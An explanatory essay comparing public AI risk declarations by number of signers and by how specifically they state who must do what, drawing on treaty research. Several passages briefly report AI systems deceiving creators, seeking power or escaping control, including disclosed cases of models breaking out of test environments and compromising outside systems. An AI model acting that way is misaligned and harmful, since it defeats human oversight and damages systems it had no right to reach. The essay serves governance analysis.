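# Breadth of signatories and specificity in AI risk declarations

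## The main declarations on AI risk and who signed them

Since March 2023, scientists, campaigners, governments and companies have published many signed texts about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). One is a single 22-word sentence, while others are several pages of policy. More than 130,000 people have signed one of them, while another has nineteen signers. Here, a *declaration* is any public text on AI risk signed by individuals, states or companies. Declarations differ in breadth, which is roughly the number and kinds of signers, and in specificity, which is roughly how exactly the text states who must do what.

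*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes these as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The models covered by the term therefore change as the technology advances. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but was surpassed long ago. *Extinction risk* is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Some signers prefer the broader term *existential risk*, which also includes outcomes that people survive but never recover from. A *non-binding agreement* records what its parties intend without placing them under a legal duty, though a party that ignores it may damage its reputation. The government declarations and company pledges described below are all non-binding. Open letters and scientists'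 statements are not agreements in this sense, since their signers mostly ask other people to act.

### Four kinds of text, and what a signature means

Most of the best-known declarations are *expert open letters*. A campaign group typically writes the text, recruits some prominent signers and then collects more signatures. One example is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter. It came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked on large-scale technological risks since 2014. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff wrote the letter after consulting the heads of several AI-focused organisations and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal) and Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley). The other signers had no part in the drafting and first heard of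 the letter when FLI approached them.

People sign open letters in a personal capacity, so a job title beside a name identifies the signer but does not commit the employer. A signature also doesn't prove agreement with every line. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledged within days that some signers of its open letter had qualified their support. FLI also had trouble checking names. Someone shared the letter on social media before the planned release, and pranksters added people who had never signed. FLI then tightened its procedure.

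Organisers also differ in whom they allow to sign. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, released its *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023 and lists the signers as either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". The scientists include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Toronto, but also Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The notable figures include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Bill Gates and Ted Lieu, a sitting US congressman. Several professors at Chinese institutions signed too.

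The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. A *red line* is an AI behaviour or use that a text says must never be allowed. The lead organisers came from two non-profits, The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety. The organisers review every submission and invite only people and organisations of "significant standing or achievement". Organisations can sign in their own name, and one AI developer, China's Z.ai, did so.

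FLI, by contrast, opened its Statement on Superintelligence of 22 October 2025 to the general public. *Superintelligence* here means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Hardin (2026), writing for FLI, lists the first signers in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. They were politically very mixed, and included Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. A retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, a papal adviser on AI, evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and Meghan also signed.

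The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) all work for companies building frontier AI. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and hundreds of less senior staff. The site carries comments from some of them, with a notice that these are personal and do not necessarily represent any company's views.

A *scientists' consensus statement* has far fewer signers, and they help to write it. The main series comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Bengio and Russell founded in 2023 with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Researchers from China and the West meet for a few days, agree on a text and sign it. The organiser, the Safe AI Forum, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories,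 according to the series' web page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, counts such meetings as "Track 2" initiatives in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). In diplomacy, the term means talks between people who are not negotiating for their governments.

There have been five IDAIS statements, each with its own subject:

- Oxford, October 2023. Signers asked governments to require registration of models above a capability threshold, along with independent audits. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the full text.
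- Beijing, March 2024. The group proposed red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators, and against systems that help to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.
- Venice, September 2024. Participants called AI safety a "global public good" and proposed international agreements on emergency preparedness, safety guarantees from developers, and research into verifying such guarantees.
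- Shanghai, July 2025. The subject was AI systems that deceive people or escape their control. The signers wanted mandatory safety evaluations and red lines that outsiders can verify.
- London, April 2026. The statement concerns cyberattacks and biological misuse. As Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports, the signers warned that non-state actors with little technical capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year.

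Officials negotiate the wording of a *government declaration*, usually for a summit, and each state then endorses it as a matter of policy. No parliament ratifies the text, and a later government can drop it. The countries represented at the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England endorsed its declaration by attending, and the text ends with a list of them that includes the United States and China.

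The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two documents. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to a declaration on the first day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On the second day, a larger group of ministers agreed to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which lists their countries in its opening. The list omits Brazil, China and Ireland, which were all on the Bletchley list, and adds Mexico and New Zealand. China signed at the Paris summit of February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. All three endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit a year later.

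In a *company pledge*, a firm commits to do something itself rather than asking others to act. The leading example also dates from Seoul, where the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names the first sixteen companies. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. Each agreed to publish a *safety framework*, a policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it does at given danger levels. The text, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes the commitments as voluntary.

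### Timeline

Signature totals for open letters keep rising after publication, so a count means little without its date. According to FLI, more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed the pause letter by 31 March 2023. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, put the total number of signatures at more than 30,000 a year after the letter was published, and in 2026 it was 31,810. Government and company lists change too, though more slowly. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined the company pledge by 7 February 2025.

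The figures below for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) come from the signer lists in its *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Word counts exclude footnotes and signer lists, and those above 30 are approximate.

| Date | Text | Organiser | Signers (date of count) | Length | Central request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter | Future of Life Institute | 31,810 researchers, executives and members of the public (2026) | 600 words | All AI labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
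| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Center for AI Safety | More than 350 scientists, executives and public figures (at release) | 22 words | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war |
| October 2023 to April 2026 | Five IDAIS statements | Safe AI Forum and academic partners | Scientists and governance experts: Oxford 19, Beijing 24, Venice 31, Shanghai 32 (each at signing); London, a similar expert group | Oxford 470 words; London 1,500 | Binding safety requirements, red lines and international coordination |
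| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | UK government | 28 countries and the EU (November 2023); 29 and the EU (October 2024) | 1,100 words | Identify frontier AI risks together and build national policies on them |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement | UK and South Korean governments | Declaration: 10 countries and the EU; Ministerial Statement: 27 and the EU (May 2024) | Two texts and an annex | Cooperate on AI safety, innovation and inclusivity, including work on thresholds for severe risks |
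| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | UK and South Korean governments | 16 companies (May 2024) | 850 words | Publish a safety framework before the next summit, and hold back a model whose risks stay too high |
| February 2025 | Paris statement | French government, with India as co-chair | About 60 countries and international bodies (at release) | A few pages | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable, and narrow digital divides |
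| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | The Future Society, French Center for AI Safety and others | More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations (by December 2026) | 180 words | Governments should agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 |
| 22 October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | 134,015 public figures and members of the public (2026) | 30 words | Ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
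| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Indian government | More than 80 countries and international organisations (at release) | A few pages | Spread access to AI and its benefits through voluntary cooperation |
| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,171 employees (second half of 2026) | 155 words | The US government should support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development |

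Several names appear more than once in the table. Bengio helped with the pause letter, founded IDAIS, and signed the CAIS statement, the red lines call and the superintelligence statement. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed the CAIS statement, two of the IDAIS texts and the red lines call, and later signed *Pacing the Frontier* as a vice president at Meta. Zhipu.ai's chief executive signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing two months before the company took the Seoul pledge. The company later renamed itself Z.ai and backed the red lines call under that name.

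In October 2026, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), after several organisations disclosed that their AI models had broken out of test environments and compromised outside systems. The signatories asked developers to keep models with strong hacking abilities disconnected from the internet by default.

The questions for each of these declarations are what its drafters gave up to get signatures and what happened after it was signed.

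## What breadth and specificity mean

The breadth of a declaration can mean how many signers it has or how much of the world's frontier AI they build. The superintelligence statement has more than 100,000 signers, while the Seoul company pledge began with sixteen companies that build much of the world's frontier AI. Specificity can also mean different things, since a text can state exactly who must act but leave open what they must do. It helps to compare the declarations on each of these measures separately.

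### Number, diversity and power to act

*Breadth* covers how many people or organisations signed, how much they differ from one another, and how much power they have over the outcome.

Signatory counts are less exact than they look. The web page of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a separate petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's main site shows nearly twice as many, possibly because the two counts date from different months. Counts of governments also vary. For the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports 86 countries and two international organisations, while CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) reports more than 90 endorsers.

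Diversity can mean a mix of countries, politics or professions, and a list may have one without the others. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter called the signers of the superintelligence letter the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, citing their political and religious mix. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) stressed professions instead, listing philosophers, legal scholars, physicists and pandemic scientists alongside the AI experts. *Pacing the Frontier* has over a thousand signers, all from one industry. Nationality also needs care, because a company does not sign for its government. China did not sign the Seoul Declaration, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes, but the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI joined the company commitments at the same summit.

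Whether signers have the power to act depends on what the text asks for. One test is how much of the request would be carried out if only the signers complied. For the Bletchley Declaration, nearly all of it would be, because the governments that endorsed it are the ones that have to act. For the pause letter, much less would be. Its early signers included two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, according to Fortune (2023), but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Even if every signer had complied, the leading labs could have continued training.

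The heads of those three labs did sign the extinction statement two months later. The organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, notes that executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but none from Meta did. The signatories had considerable power over the outcome, but the one-sentence statement did not specify what they should do.

*Pacing the Frontier* addresses its request to the US government, which the signers do not control, but the most senior signers have a large say in how fast their own companies develop AI. One signer, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

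### Six elements of specificity

*Specificity* is how far a text fixes six things:

- Actor: who has to do something.
- Action: what they have to do or stop doing.
- Threshold: the level of capability or risk at which the request starts to apply.
- Date: when the action starts, ends or falls due.
- Check: who verifies that it happened, or how.
- Consequence: what follows for those who do not comply.

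The list borrows from research on international law. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) rate agreements on three scales that can vary independently. *Obligation* is whether the parties are legally bound. *Precision* is how far a rule "narrows the scope for reasonable interpretation". *Delegation* is how much authority outside parties have to interpret and apply the rules. The first four elements above concern precision, while check and consequence are closer to delegation. Counting all six makes sense for declarations on AI risk because readers will usually want to know both what the signers asked for and what happens after the signing.

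Specificity is different from *stringency*, which is how much a text would change behaviour if followed, though people often confuse the two. Abbott and colleagues give an example they credit to the legal scholar Fred Schauer. Suppose drivers normally drive at 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean ten less than usual. The vague instruction brings them down to 40, while a precise limit of 55 changes nothing. The superintelligence statement is a little like "drive slowly". It names no one who should act, but a ban would stop AI companies from building what its introduction describes as their stated goal.

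*Bindingness*, meaning whether a text creates legal duties, is separate from both breadth and specificity. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West agreement on security in Europe, was explicitly non-binding but moderately precise. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was a binding treaty, but most of its commitments were in general language. Like the Helsinki text, the Seoul company commitments have no legal force, but they name companies and set a deadline. Signing a treaty may not create legal duties either. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which would be the first binding international treaty in the field. Eighteen countries and the European Union had signed it by March 2026, but none had ratified it, so it did not yet bind anyone.

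A text can also have *clarity* without specificity. The extinction statement's main claim, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", is clear, but it doesn't identify who should do the mitigating or what steps they should take. The rest of the sentence only adds a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety didn't need to name an actor or a deadline to meet its stated aims, which were to open up discussion and to create *common knowledge*, the state in which everyone knows a thing and knows that everyone else knows it.

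Length is a poor guide too. The Bletchley Declaration is more than thirty times as long as the superintelligence statement, but both get the same score below.

### Two texts scored step by step

A text's score is based on its central request. Each element is scored on the most exact wording that applies to that request. An element gets 2 points if the wording leaves only narrow doubts, 1 if the text touches on the element but leaves it largely open, and 0 if the element is missing. The maximum total is 12.

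The central request of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter is a halt in training. It is addressed to "all AI labs", which leaves little doubt about who should act (2 points). Stopping training is a definite act that an outsider could recognise (2). The threshold is any system "more powerful than GPT-4". A strict scorer might give this 1 because the letter has no measure of power, such as the amount of computing used in training. But a named model is a firm reference point, and few labs in March 2023 can have been unsure whether they were above or below it (2). The pause should start immediately and last "at least 6 months" (2).

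The letter is weaker on the remaining two elements, verification and consequences. It calls for a "public and verifiable" pause but suggests neither a verifier nor a method (1). It also asks for outside experts to audit the safety protocols that labs would write during the pause, but that is a separate request and earns no points here. If the labs cannot arrange a pause quickly, the letter says, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". That is a threat of sorts, but the letter doesn't define "quickly" and the signers had no power to order a moratorium (1). The total is 10.

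The Bletchley Declaration mainly calls on governments to work out the risks of frontier AI together and base policies on them. The actors are easy to identify because the UK government's text ends with a list of the countries that took part (2). The action is much less specific. The governments resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", and they recognise that approaches may differ according to "national circumstances". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in the text, and each use lets a government decide for itself (1). The threshold for action is also loose. The declaration defines frontier AI, which shows which models the governments have in mind, but it sets no level of danger at which anyone must act (1).

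The only future date mentioned is in the hope of "meeting again in 2024", which sets a time for the next summit but not for the policies (0). The governments encourage developers to be transparent about their plans, but nobody checks the governments (0), and a government that does nothing faces no consequence (0). The total score is 4.

A scorer could reasonably take one point off the pause letter for the threshold and another for the consequence, lowering its score to 8, and give Bletchley one more point for the summit date and another for developers' transparency, raising its score to 6. These changes would shrink the gap from six points to two, but the pause letter would still score higher.

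### Scores for eight declarations

The table uses the same method for the six other texts. The IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came from the group's Beijing meeting.

| Text | Actor | Action | Threshold | Date | Check | Consequence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's pause letter | 2: "all AI labs" | 2: "pause" training | 2: "more powerful than GPT-4" | 2: "at least 6 months" | 1: "public and verifiable" | 1: "governments should step in" | 10 |
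| IDAIS's Beijing statement | 2: "Domestic regulators" | 2: "implement domestic registration" | 1: "certain compute or capability thresholds" | 1: "immediately", with no deadline | 2: "international audit" | 2: "Access to global markets should be conditioned" | 10 |
| Seoul company commitments, in AGORA's copy | 2: sixteen named companies | 2: "publishing a safety framework" | 1: "Set out thresholds" | 2: "by the upcoming AI Summit in France" | 1: "Provide public transparency" | 0 | 8 |
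| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | 2: "governments" | 1: "reach an international agreement" | 1: "shared thresholds" | 2: "by the end of 2026" | 1: "verifiable" | 1: "robust enforcement mechanisms" | 8 |
| UK government's Bletchley Declaration | 2: "our countries" | 1: "as appropriate act" | 1: "today's most advanced models" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement | 0 | 2: "a prohibition" | 1: "significantly outperform all humans" | 1: "not lifted before" two conditions hold | 0 | 0 | 4 |
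| *Pacing the Frontier* | 2: "the U.S. government" | 1: "support an international effort" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Center for AI Safety's extinction statement | 0 | 0: an aim, but no step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bletchley and the superintelligence statement both have a total of 4, but for nearly opposite reasons. At Bletchley, named governments made a loose promise, while the superintelligence signers want something definite and drastic but don't specify who should do it.

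Several of these scores could reasonably be different. The red lines call gets 1 for action because the organisers endorse no particular red line and leave the content to negotiators, but 2 is defensible because it is easy to observe whether governments have reached an agreement by a given date. In the Seoul text, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. That is a consequence for the model, but the text gets 0 because a company that breaks the promise suffers nothing. The superintelligence statement's threshold comes from the introductory paragraph, so a scorer who read only the numbered statement would give 0. Another scorer might credit the statement with an implied actor, since a prohibition normally requires a government.

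The best evidence on how much two careful people would disagree in practice comes from a closely related exercise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke a set of company pledges from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to 16 companies. Two of the researchers independently gave all 480 scores and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because about half of the final scores were positive, and two people guessing "yes" at that rate would have agreed about half the time.

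Wang and colleagues scored what companies did, whereas the table scores wording, but ambiguous wording was one of their main sources of disagreement. In one pledge, companies "commit generally" to several goals, including protecting children. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. If scorers still disagree about a sentence after reading it carefully, that is a fair sign that the sentence is vague.

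A finer scale would probably make the coding worse. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, started with detailed scales for coding 211 environmental treaties, but switched to yes-or-no variables because many categories had few treaties or none and the coding became much less reliable. The three-point scale above is a compromise between these approaches, and the ranking doesn't depend on it. Counting only the elements with full marks gives four each for the pause letter and the Beijing statement, three for Seoul, two for the red lines call, one each for Bletchley, superintelligence and *Pacing the Frontier*, and none for the extinction statement.

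### Do more specific texts get fewer signers?

On these numbers, breadth and specificity have no simple relationship. The pause letter and the Beijing statement both have the highest specificity score, but the pause letter has 31,810 signatures and the Beijing statement has 24. The extinction statement has the lowest possible score and launched with a little over 350 signatures. The superintelligence statement has by far the most signatures and scores in the lower half of the table, although its one definite element is a demand for an outright ban.

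This is a weak test, because the organisers largely decided how many people could sign, so the counts don't show how many would have signed each text if all had been open to everyone. They do show that a specific demand can attract tens of thousands of names. The pause letter is better evidence of this than the superintelligence statement, which is specific mainly about the action.

The simple claim looks stronger among governments. The New Delhi declaration has about three times as many endorsers as Bletchley had, and Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments in it. Two summits are little evidence, but the environmental treaties offer a larger sample. Bernauer and colleagues counted how many countries had ratified each treaty by 2006. Allowing for age and subject, treaties with specific numerical targets had about 30% fewer ratifications than those without.

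Monitoring and enforcement provisions made no detectable difference, although the researchers could not rule out that most of these provisions were too weak to have an effect. This is a reason to look at the six elements separately as well as at their sum. Ratifying a treaty creates legal duties, so governments may be less wary of detail in a non-binding declaration.

Signatories' power to act shows a clearer pattern than their number. Huge numbers of people signed the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did sign the extinction statement, which scores 0 for specificity, and Anthropic's head later signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which scores 3. Specific demands may therefore affect who signs more than how many people sign.

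I would say only "may", because the more specific texts here were also more stringent. Both texts that the company heads did not sign would have stopped work their companies were doing or planning. They might also have refused a vaguer text with the same aim.

The Seoul commitments are the main exception. They score 8, and all the companies that had to carry them out signed. Their precise requirements concern publishing a document by a certain date. Each company sets its own danger thresholds, and none faces a penalty for breaking its commitments.

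## Why added detail loses signers, and when it does not

Signer lists show who signed which text, but they don't explain why detail should put anyone off. The usual explanation is an argument about clauses. A *clause* here is any part of a text that a reader could accept or reject separately, such as a demand, a deadline or a stated reason for concern. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

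1. People sign a text only if they find no clause in it unacceptable.
2. Every clause is unacceptable to someone.
3. So each added clause can shrink the pool of signers and can never enlarge it.

If the first premise holds, a longer text can't gain signers, because anyone who accepts all its clauses would also have signed the shorter version. The second premise means that every clause would lose someone if it stood alone. But adding a clause to a longer text loses no one if everyone who objects to it has already refused to sign.

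### An invented example

Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign group invites 1,000 experts to sign a letter, and each signs only if they accept every clause. Each clause is acceptable to 80% of them, and whether an expert accepts one clause doesn't help predict whether they accept another. With *n* clauses, the expected number of signers is 1,000 × 0.8ⁿ, which is 800 for one clause, 512 for three and about 262 for six. Six clauses together therefore lose nearly three quarters of the experts, even though few people would call a clause with 80% support controversial.

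The number of signers depends heavily on whether the same people object to different clauses. If the same 200 people object to every clause, the letter keeps 800 signers however many clauses it has. If a different 200 people object to each clause, three clauses leave 400 signers and five leave none. In real groups, objections probably overlap more than they would by chance but less than completely, because someone who distrusts AI regulation is likely to dislike several regulatory clauses. The table includes one such case, in which 100 experts reject every clause and the other 900 object to each clause independently, at a rate that keeps overall support for each clause at 80%.

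| Clauses | Signers, independent objections | Signers, 100 people reject everything | Signers, same 200 people always object | Clauses × signers, independent objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 2 | 640 | 711 | 800 | 1,280 |
| 3 | 512 | 632 | 800 | 1,536 |
| 4 | 410 | 562 | 800 | 1,638 |
| 5 | 328 | 499 | 800 | 1,638 |
| 6 | 262 | 444 | 800 | 1,573 |

A drafter therefore needs to know both how many people support each clause and whether the same people object to different clauses. Two sets of clauses with identical support can produce very different lists of signatories if the objectors overlap more in one set than in the other.

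Drafters presumably also care about what people are signing, so the last column multiplies the number of clauses by the number of signers as a crude measure of impact. This measure is highest at four and five clauses, which tie because going from four to five multiplies the content by 5/4 and the signers by 4/5. Adding a clause raises the measure before that point and lowers it afterward. If each clause had 90% support, the tie would be between nine and ten clauses, and with 50% support it would be between one and two.

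Finus and Maus reach a related result for environmental treaties in *Modesty May Pay*. In their model, a treaty with modest pollution cuts can attract more members and be more successful than an ambitious one, though it still falls short of the ideal.

Multiplying clauses by signers gives the ten-thousandth signature as much weight as the first, which seems wrong. If impact grew with the square root of the number of signers instead, the best letter in the independent case would have nine clauses. So the example doesn't support any particular length.

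### What the example leaves out

All signers count equally in this arithmetic. Suppose ten of the 1,000 experts run the leading AI companies, and only three in ten of them would accept each clause that restricts their work. Two such clauses would leave about one company head on the list, while the total would still be around 640. Something like this could explain why the heads of the leading companies did not sign the pause letter or the superintelligence statement.

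People also sign texts they partly disagree with, as some signers of the pause letter did. This contradicts the first premise, because they weigh a clause they disagree with against the rest of the text instead of refusing to sign because of it.

Others refuse to sign a text because of what it lacks. An expert may think that a general statement of concern is not worth signing. Adding a clause can therefore gain signers as well as lose them, and the argument above covers only the losses. If a second clause cut the original pool from 800 to 640 but brought in 200 people who had found the first version too general, the longer letter would have 840 signers.

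Detail can make a demand easier to accept by limiting it. A call to "restrict dangerous AI" could cover almost anything, so a cautious reader may refuse it. A call to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons commits the same reader to much less. The precise instruction in Schauer's driving example was also the less demanding one. The clause argument therefore works for detail that adds a demand but not for detail that limits one.

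### When one reluctant party sets the terms

Political scientists have a related theory about states, which Arild Underdal called the law of the least ambitious program in 1980. Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, set out its three assumptions: a decision needs the consent of every state it will apply to, states judge proposals by their expected consequences, and each state cares only about its own gains. From these, Underdal concluded that the states can agree only on "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

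Underdal's theory describes a different mechanism from the one in the example, where the text is fixed and anyone who dislikes it doesn't sign. In his theory, the set of signers is fixed, and the other states weaken the text until the most reluctant one accepts it. The signer count therefore doesn't show how much the text was weakened to get every state to sign.

Underdal allowed for exceptions. Arguments, political pressure and *side payments* (compensation for agreeing) can win over a reluctant state. In 1998 Underdal added that only *pivotal* parties, those whose absence would make the agreement fail, have a real veto. Even a superpower may not be pivotal. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, entered into force even though the United States had repudiated it.

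Hovi and Sprinz add further limits. Many international bodies can decide by majority vote, although they do so less often than their written rules suggest. In a database of environmental agreements that the two authors cite, unanimity or consensus makes up 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of those that states use in practice. Unanimity also doesn't always favour the least ambitious state. Once states have adopted a measure that stays in force until they all agree to drop it, the state that favours it most can block its repeal.

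Reluctant states also give in sometimes. In the 1980s the United Kingdom was the least ambitious member in European negotiations over pollution from large power plants. Other governments compensated the countries that had sided with it. This left the UK isolated, and it made concessions.

Little of this applies directly to an open letter. Most signers of the pause letter first saw it after the wording was final, and no one could stop its release by refusing to sign. The assumption that signers consider only their own gains is also doubtful for a letter, since most signers ask other people to act and bear little of the burden themselves.

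Underdal's point about pivotal parties applies better here. If organisers believe a letter will be worthless without certain famous names, those people can veto the wording even though no rule gives them that power. Organisers can therefore create a least ambitious party by deciding whose signatures they need.

The theory fits scientists' consensus statements better, because the signers negotiate the text, and it fits government declarations better still. Even so, the Paris statement of February 2025 went ahead without signatures from the United States and the United Kingdom.

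### Shallow treaties and high compliance

A weak text can look successful because its signers find it easy to obey. Some scholars had noticed that states usually comply with treaties, even without much enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states choose which treaties to make, and mostly choose ones that require little of them.

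They compare this to a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75%. Orchestras in both districts make equally few mistakes, so the board member decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may simply have switched to easier music. Counting mistakes is informative only if the listener also accounts for the difficulty of the pieces.

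For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is *depth*, which Downs and colleagues define as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth is therefore a measure of stringency rather than specificity. In their theory, deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because states gain more by cheating. They illustrate this with two countries that start with 100% tariffs. A treaty that cuts the tariffs by 5% holds if a cheater faces two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

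Downs and colleagues describe several prominent agreements that demanded little. SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of weapons to grow by 50–70%. Most of the cuts under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came before governments ratified it. Governments reached consensus on a Mediterranean cleanup plan by removing any meaningful restrictions on dumping, and pollution then increased. Some later arms agreements did require deep cuts without much enforcement, but Downs and colleagues suspect that the collapse of the Soviet Union explains them.

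Later writers often cite this work as evidence for a trade-off between depth and participation. Bernauer and colleagues, for example, quote the Mediterranean case to illustrate the supposed dilemma. Downs and colleagues were more cautious in the 1996 article. They suggest that keeping unreliable states out might allow deeper cooperation among the rest, but when they ask whether states face this choice, they answer, "We do not know." Their evidence is about depth and enforcement, and they never compare the membership of deep and shallow treaties.

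The theory of cheating and retaliation has little bearing on open letters, because their signers have usually made no promise they could break. Company pledges and government declarations do contain promises, but the signers help choose them and may choose ones that are easy to keep. High compliance with such a text is therefore good news only if the signers would otherwise have behaved differently.

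### One rule for everyone, or different duties

A more formal case for the trade-off assumes that all members must follow the same rule. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains it with a voting model from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. Eleven states are ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most, and those that join set a single limit by majority vote. The winning limit is the one the middle member favours. The middle member is state six if all eleven join, but state three if only the five greenest join, so the smaller group sets a stricter limit.

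In many treaties, however, members have different duties. The Kyoto Protocol set a separate emissions level for each country with a target. Gilligan imagines three states that share a polluted body of water. Two are keen to clean it up and one is reluctant. If the two keen states have agreed on strict limits for themselves, they have no reason to relax those limits when the third joins. The reluctant state wants to keep its own pollution high and gains nothing if its neighbours pollute more. A treaty with two strict limits and one loose limit leaves all three better off.

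The keen states may even do more. In Gilligan's numerical example, four states would each choose a pollution level of 1 without a treaty, and a fifth would choose 2. One of the four proposes the treaty's terms.

| | Proposer | Each of the other three | Fifth state | Total pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty without the fifth state | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |
| Treaty with all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

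Adding the heaviest polluter reduces total pollution by more than a third compared with the smaller treaty. The other states benefit from its cuts, so the proposer can ask three of them for much deeper cuts in return. The proposer itself cuts slightly less.

This result depends on the model's requirement that every invited state agree before the treaty takes effect. The fifth state would be better off outside the four-state treaty, polluting freely while the others clean up, and it joins only because refusing would delay the whole treaty. Real treaties usually come into force without everyone, which Gilligan acknowledges as a limitation.

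The trade-off also returns when members need a common policy. Countries that share a currency, for example, have a single money supply. Before the euro was introduced, European governments set strict entry conditions and discussed letting a "hard core" of countries join first.

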